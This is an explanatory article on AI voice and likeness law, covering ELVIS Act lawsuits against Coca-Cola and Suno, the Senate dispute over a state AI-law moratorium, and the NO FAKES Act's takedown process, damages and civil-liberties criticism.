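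### The lawsuits so far

Johnny Cash's estate sued Coca-Cola under the Act in November 2025 in a case that does not involve AI. The estate alleges that the company hired a tribute singer for a college football commercial, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Johnny Cash estate hits Coca-Cola with ELVIS Act lawsuit over sound-alike singer*. The Coca-Cola Company (2026) admitted in its May 8 answer that the ad used a hired singer whose voice was not Cash's, but denied that he was a sound-alike. It also argued that the First Amendment bars the claims and that federal law preempts the state-law claims. The court does not appear to have ruled on either defense.

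The estate may have a harder time than Midler or Waits did. IP & Media Law Updates' *Did Coca-Cola Walk the Line or Did it Violate Johnny Cash's Right* notes that earlier plaintiffs could often show that the song was associated with them, or that the advertiser had asked permission and been refused. The Coca-Cola song was new, and the post describes only its first half as sounding much like Cash. Even if the estate wins, the case may reveal little about the Act's newest parts, because an imitation in a commercial falls under the old advertising rule, which the Act extended to cover voice.

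A better test of the ELVIS Act is the lawsuit that Elvis Presley Enterprises and other rights holders filed against the AI music generator Suno in federal court in California on November 6, 2026. They submitted nearly 50 recordings that they say infringe Presley's likeness and their copyrights, and they want Suno to destroy unauthorized copies, including those in its datasets. *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator* (Henderson, 2026) reports that Suno responded that it does not allow prompts naming specific artists and that it screens uploaded audio. *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee’s ELVIS Act* (So, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs say the recordings contradict Suno's claims about its safeguards and contain a voice "readily identifiable" as Presley's.

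Suno can argue that imitating Presley is not the primary purpose of a tool that makes all kinds of music. The plaintiffs may do better with the publishing provision, if they can show that Suno itself makes the voice available and knows it has no permission. Their copyright claims, which cover 859 works, do not depend on the ELVIS Act and could decide much of the case.

The legislature does not seem to have changed the liability rules since the 2024 Act. Counsel Stack's *Unauthorized use prohibited*, which reproduces that section as of 2026, lists no later amendment.

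### The Senate fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package, which included a ten-year pause on enforcing state AI laws. Cruz took up the idea in the Senate. Budget rules made a plain ban difficult to include, so his version tied the pause to federal broadband money. He argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies in their competition with China.

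At her Judiciary subcommittee's deepfake hearing that month, Blackburn said that Tennessee needed its protections and that Congress should not call for a moratorium until it had passed a federal law to replace them. The moratorium might not have blocked the ELVIS Act, which applies to human imitators as well as AI. But the act's tool provision explicitly covers algorithms and software, so an AI company could reasonably have argued that the moratorium applied.

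On June 29, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise. The pause would last five years, and states could keep laws on child safety and on the use of a person's name, image, voice or likeness if those laws did not place an undue burden on AI systems. That condition could have removed much of the protection Blackburn had won, because a company facing an ELVIS Act claim could have argued that the Act was an undue burden.

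The deal lasted about a day before Blackburn withdrew on June 30, saying the language was not acceptable to the people who most needed the protections. She then joined Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, in an amendment to remove the pause entirely. The Senate adopted it on July 1 by 99 votes to 1, with Cruz voting in favor. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a cosponsor of the NO FAKES Act, voted against. Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026) traces the later feud between Blackburn and Cruz to the collapse of this deal.

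The ELVIS Act's role as a model for federal law is less clear than its role in that fight. When Blackburn and her colleagues introduced the revised NO FAKES Act in May 2026, the head of the Nashville Songwriters Association International said that it "emulates" the Tennessee law. Blackburn's statement in the same release mentioned Tennessee's creative community but not the ELVIS Act. She and three other senators had published a draft of the NO FAKES Act in October 2023, three months before Tennessee's governor announced the ELVIS Act, so the federal bill cannot have started as a copy. The NO FAKES Act would preempt future state laws on digital replicas, which is consistent with her 2025 position that Congress should not displace state protections without providing its own.

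## The NO FAKES Act and Cruz's objections

The NO FAKES Act would give everyone a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. It covers far more material than the TAKE IT DOWN Act because it is not limited to sexual replicas. Cruz has twice stopped the Senate from passing it by unanimous consent, arguing that it threatens free speech. His objection is strongest against the bill's removal process, which makes it much easier to take down a lawful video than to restore it.

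### Four versions in three years

Coons and Blackburn have led the NO FAKES Act since October 2023, when they published a discussion draft with Klobuchar and Thom Tillis. They introduced the bill in 2024 and again in April 2025. The first version had a notice-and-takedown system like the one in copyright law, but with fewer safeguards, according to EFF. The 2025 version extended that system to more services, required platforms to keep removed material from reappearing, and added liability for toolmakers. Senators spent much of Blackburn's May 2025 hearing on efforts to pass the bill (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025).

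The current version, S. 4591, dates from May 20, 2026. Its most significant change is a counter-notice procedure, according to the law firm Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). Earlier versions gave the person who posted a video no formal way to contest its removal. The new text also exempts nonprofit libraries and archives, as well as noncommercial work at accredited nonprofit schools and universities, and makes technical changes for music streaming services.

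Eight Democrats and eight Republicans sponsor the bill. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Amy Klobuchar are the only sponsors who sit on the Commerce subcommittee. Blackburn's office lists supporters that include the major record labels, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, Disney, YouTube, TikTok and OpenAI. Spotify praised the improvements to the bill but said there was "still work to do."

The bill has advantages for the technology companies that support it. It shields general-purpose AI tools from liability for the replicas their users make, a protection the industry had asked Tennessee for. YouTube already has a system for matching copyrighted material, so a duty to catch repeat uploads would probably burden it less than it would a small competitor.

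### The right and its limits

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), in the version that the Judiciary Committee sent to the full Senate, defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as a particular individual. This definition excludes cartoons and human impressionists. The bill would therefore not restrict a Johnny Cash tribute band, whether or not the ELVIS Act does.

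Making a replica available to the public without permission breaks the rule, even if no one profits, is deceived or is harmed. An ordinary user breaks it only if they know the replica is unauthorized or deliberately avoid finding out. Companies can also be liable for offering a tool if they design it mainly to copy specific people without permission, if it has little other commercial use, or if they market it for that purpose.

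A living person cannot sell the right or lose it in bankruptcy, but can license it for up to ten years at a time in a signed document that includes a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A license for a minor can last only five years, ends when the minor turns 18 and needs a court's approval. These limits do not apply where a union contract covers digital replicas. The limits give singers more protection than Tennessee's "freely assignable" right, although a film or song made under a license can stay in use after the license expires.

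The right lasts ten years after death. Heirs can then renew it for five years at a time if they show recent authorized use, up to 70 years after death. Keeping an old recording on sale counts as use. Heirs of people who died long ago can register too, so Elvis Presley's estate could hold the federal right until 2047. The estate's Tennessee right could last longer.

The bill makes exceptions for:

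- news, public affairs and sports coverage, if the replica is relevant to the subject;
- documentaries and biographical works, including partly fictional ones, unless they create a false impression that the person really took part;
- "bona fide" commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody that is consistent with the public interest;
- fleeting or negligible uses; and
- advertisements for any of these.

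None of the exceptions covers sexually explicit replicas. The documentary exception also excludes replicas in songs that accompany a film, unless the First Amendment protects the use.

Labeling a replica as AI-made is no defense, because the bill is meant to give people control over their likeness, not only to prevent deception. An honest label could still help a documentary maker show that the film creates no false impression, since the bill does not forbid using it as evidence.

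A separate provision protects someone whose AI-generated character resembles a real person purely by coincidence, but only if the real person lacks public recognition or has a likeness with no commercial value.

### What would remain of Tennessee's law

The bill would preempt state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, such as songs and films, except those under state laws that existed on January 2, 2025. The ELVIS Act took effect six months before that date, so it should survive, including its provision on tools, which would let a singer in Nashville use both laws.

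The exception for older state laws does not appear to be limited to laws written specifically about digital replicas. The bill uses the words "specifically regulating" in its separate exception for state laws on sexual and election-related replicas, but not in this one. So a company would seem to have a weak argument that the ELVIS Act falls outside the exception because the act never mentions digital replicas.

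Tennessee would have less freedom to expand its protections later, because the federal law could preempt a new state claim over AI songs. Other states could no longer copy the ELVIS Act in full. NetChoice rightly complains that the bill would not create the uniform national standard its sponsors promised, since companies would face the federal law in addition to every older state law.

For platforms, the bigger change may be to Section 230 immunity. The bill's text classifies it as an intellectual property law, so the immunity would not cover claims under it. A singer could therefore bring the federal claim in Los Angeles or Nashville without the uncertainty that surrounds the Tennessee claim.

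### How a video comes down, and whether it goes back up

A mayoral candidate who objected to a realistic AI video of herself on a video-sharing site would go through these steps:

1. She, or someone she authorizes, sends a signed notice to the agent that the site has registered with the Copyright Office. The notice must identify her, locate the video, and state a good-faith belief that the replica is unauthorized and that no exception applies.
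2. The site removes the video "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible." There is no 48-hour deadline.
3. The site also removes matching copies that people upload after it has processed the notice.
4. It notifies both the candidate and the person who posted the video.
5. The poster can send a counter-notice. He has to sign it by hand in front of a notary, explain under penalty of perjury why the removal was a mistake, give his contact details and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court.
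6. If the site "opts" to restore the video, it sends her the counter-notice and waits at least 14 days. If she sues, the video has to stay down.

A site that follows the process gets a safe harbor. IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026) quotes a "No Duty to Monitor" clause, under which the site does not have to search for replicas on its own initiative. But the clause makes an exception for the matching duty in the third step, and meeting that duty in practice requires a filter.

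That duty is almost the reverse of the TAKE IT DOWN Act's, which covers existing copies but not later uploads. Under the NO FAKES Act, the candidate might need to report each copy that was online before her notice. A filter also cannot detect why someone reposted a clip, so it could remove a copy that a critic uploaded to show that it was fake.

The NO FAKES Act does not guarantee that challenged content goes back up, although Blackburn has said that it does. A platform keeps its safe harbor whether it restores the content or ignores the counter-notice, and restoring it brings extra work and some risk of a lawsuit. The bill also sets a minimum waiting period but no maximum. Copyright law gives platforms a stronger reason to restore content and sets a deadline.

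The notary requirement is hard to justify. The candidate can sign her notice electronically, and copyright law accepts electronic signatures on counter-notices. To send a counter-notice, an anonymous critic would also have to reveal his address to the candidate he had mocked. Even if he didn't send one, she could ask a court clerk for a subpoena ordering the site to identify him. The clerk must issue it if the paperwork is in order, without a judge first deciding whether the video is lawful.

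The bill does more than the TAKE IT DOWN Act to deter false complaints. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents a material fact in a notice owes at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exceptions in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation. That should discourage record labels and campaigns from sending careless notices. However, the person who posted the material would usually have to sue to collect. He also risks the same penalty for knowingly misrepresenting a material fact in a counter-notice or for sending one without first considering the issues in good faith.

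### What a violation would cost

The injured person can recover actual losses plus the violator's profits, or a fixed sum if that is larger:

| Who distributed the replica | Fixed damages |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that made a good-faith effort to comply | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that did not | $5,000 per violation, up to $750,000 per work |

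A platform in the last row would reach the $750,000 cap with 150 unauthorized copies of one fake song, at $5,000 each. Each unauthorized display and transmission also counts, so a single upload that 150 people played could arguably be enough. Ten different songs would raise the maximum to $7.5 million, and courts could add punitive damages for willful violations.

NetChoice argues that the gap between $25,000 and $750,000 would push platforms to remove lawful posts. The incentive is real but probably smaller than those figures suggest. The higher scale depends on whether a platform made a good-faith effort to meet its obligations, so one with a working removal system should not face it merely for misjudging one video. A plaintiff could argue that refusing a valid notice is itself a failure to comply, and the text does not clearly settle the question.

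The bill also limits a platform's liability to actual damages if the platform reasonably but wrongly believes a video is not a digital replica. The limit does not apply when a platform knows a video is a replica but reasonably believes it is satire. That decision is harder and matters more for political speech.

### The committee vote and the floor

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on June 18, 2026. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), a release from Blackburn's office, called the vote unanimous. But a voice vote leaves no record of individual positions, and Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported that four senators expressed reservations.

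Three of the four were Republicans: Cruz, Mike Lee of Utah and Eric Schmitt of Missouri. Lee worried that protecting creators could "inadvertently chill free speech." Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, thought the bill had improved substantially but wanted its duties better tailored to streaming services, video game developers and platforms of different sizes. The committee had just adopted an amendment adding the provision on coincidental resemblance. The amended text's definition of user uploads also excludes material that players generate inside video games.

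Blackburn was then negotiating with the White House over a larger package that would have combined the NO FAKES Act with children's online safety rules, age verification and limited preemption of state AI laws. Cruz told Trump in an Oval Office meeting that the package had no realistic chance of passing the Senate, Raw Story reports, citing Politico.

On September 30, Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the NO FAKES Act by unanimous consent. Cruz, who had reportedly supported it in committee, objected that it was not ready. He asked whether it might apply to AI images like those Trump shares, or to satire from sites like The Onion. "I am happy to work with you," he told Blackburn. "But at least as of now, I object." Coons answered that the bill had been through hearings and a markup and was the "most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is."

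Cruz objected again on November 17. The Senate does not appear to have acted on the bill since. Supporters could still seek a recorded vote, in which one senator's objection would not defeat the bill, but little time remains before it lapses in January.

### Whose speech is at risk

The sponsors' best example comes from a Baltimore high school. Police charged its athletic director after he allegedly used AI to fake a recording of the principal making racist remarks. The recording was not sexual, so the TAKE IT DOWN Act would not have helped the principal. He could sue for defamation, but Section 230 would generally protect a site that kept hosting the recording. The NO FAKES Act would give him a way to get the recording removed without first winning a lawsuit.

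Blackburn also presents the bill as a way to fight scams. That is fair for public advertisements that use a celebrity's face, but less so for calls like the one that frightened the family in Pierce County. A cloned voice on a private phone call is probably not available "to the public," so the bill would cover that fraud mainly if the caller had used a tool built to copy specific people.

The recording industry argues that the bill is a broad compromise. RIAA's *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026) cites support for the bill in the White House's legislative framework for AI, and the association says that 92 percent of Americans worry about the effects of deepfakes. That figure measures concern about deepfakes, not support for the bill's removal process, and major civil-liberties groups oppose the bill.

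Some of those groups object to the right itself. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) argued that an earlier version of the bill would turn a narrow protection into a broad property right. FIRE would instead rely on existing limits on speech, such as fraud and defamation law. In July 2025, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) joined the American Civil Liberties Union, EFF and others in warning by letter that the bill would "struggle to survive constitutional review." They asked for narrower measures to fill specific gaps in existing law.

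EFF still opposed the bill after the counter-notice was added in 2026. That June it signed another coalition letter, which warned that complaints would become what EFF called a "heckler's veto" over legal speech. This is a persuasive criticism of the process. But EFF's *Tell Congress* (2026) goes too far in claiming that the bill would create a property right in a person's "general style." A song in Drake's style is not a digital replica unless listeners can readily identify the voice as his.

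Cruz's example of The Onion is fairly easy to answer, because the bill explicitly protects satire. His other example, AI videos in the Los Angeles mayor's race, is harder. A realistic video that mocks a candidate should qualify as satire or commentary, but the candidate can send a notice before a court has considered whether it does. If the site removed the video in the last two weeks of the campaign, the 14-day wait would keep it offline past election day, even if the poster found a notary immediately.

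The site could refuse to remove the satirical video, but it would have to judge whether the satire was "bona fide" and consistent with the public interest, and risk being wrong. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, points out that the First Amendment contains neither limit. People who dislike a video of themselves will often sincerely believe that it serves no public interest.

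Two of the bill's sponsors have made this worry more credible. According to Cato, Peter Welch of Vermont argued at the markup that the bill was needed to stop an AI ad attacking Becca Balint, a Vermont congresswoman who supports the House version, because the ad "was not satire." Klobuchar used a fake video of herself to argue for the bill in an op-ed, and Techdirt's *Amy Klobuchar Wants To Break The Internet* objected that the video was obvious satire. Realistic fakes can seriously mislead voters, but if senators already expect the bill to remove political videos, campaigns will probably try to use it that way.

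Cruz's position is also somewhat awkward, because his own TAKE IT DOWN Act has no counter-notice process and no penalty for false complaints. His best defense is that intimate images are a much narrower category than realistic replicas in general, so mistaken removals under his law threaten less political speech.

Fairly small changes could address much of Cruz's objection. Congress could require platforms to restore a video after a valid counter-notice, accept electronic signatures, and reduce damages for platforms that reasonably believe a replica is satire. Singers and the Baltimore principal would keep nearly all of their protection. The changes would not satisfy FIRE, which objects to the property right itself, and would not fully solve the election problem unless Congress also shortened the 14-day wait.
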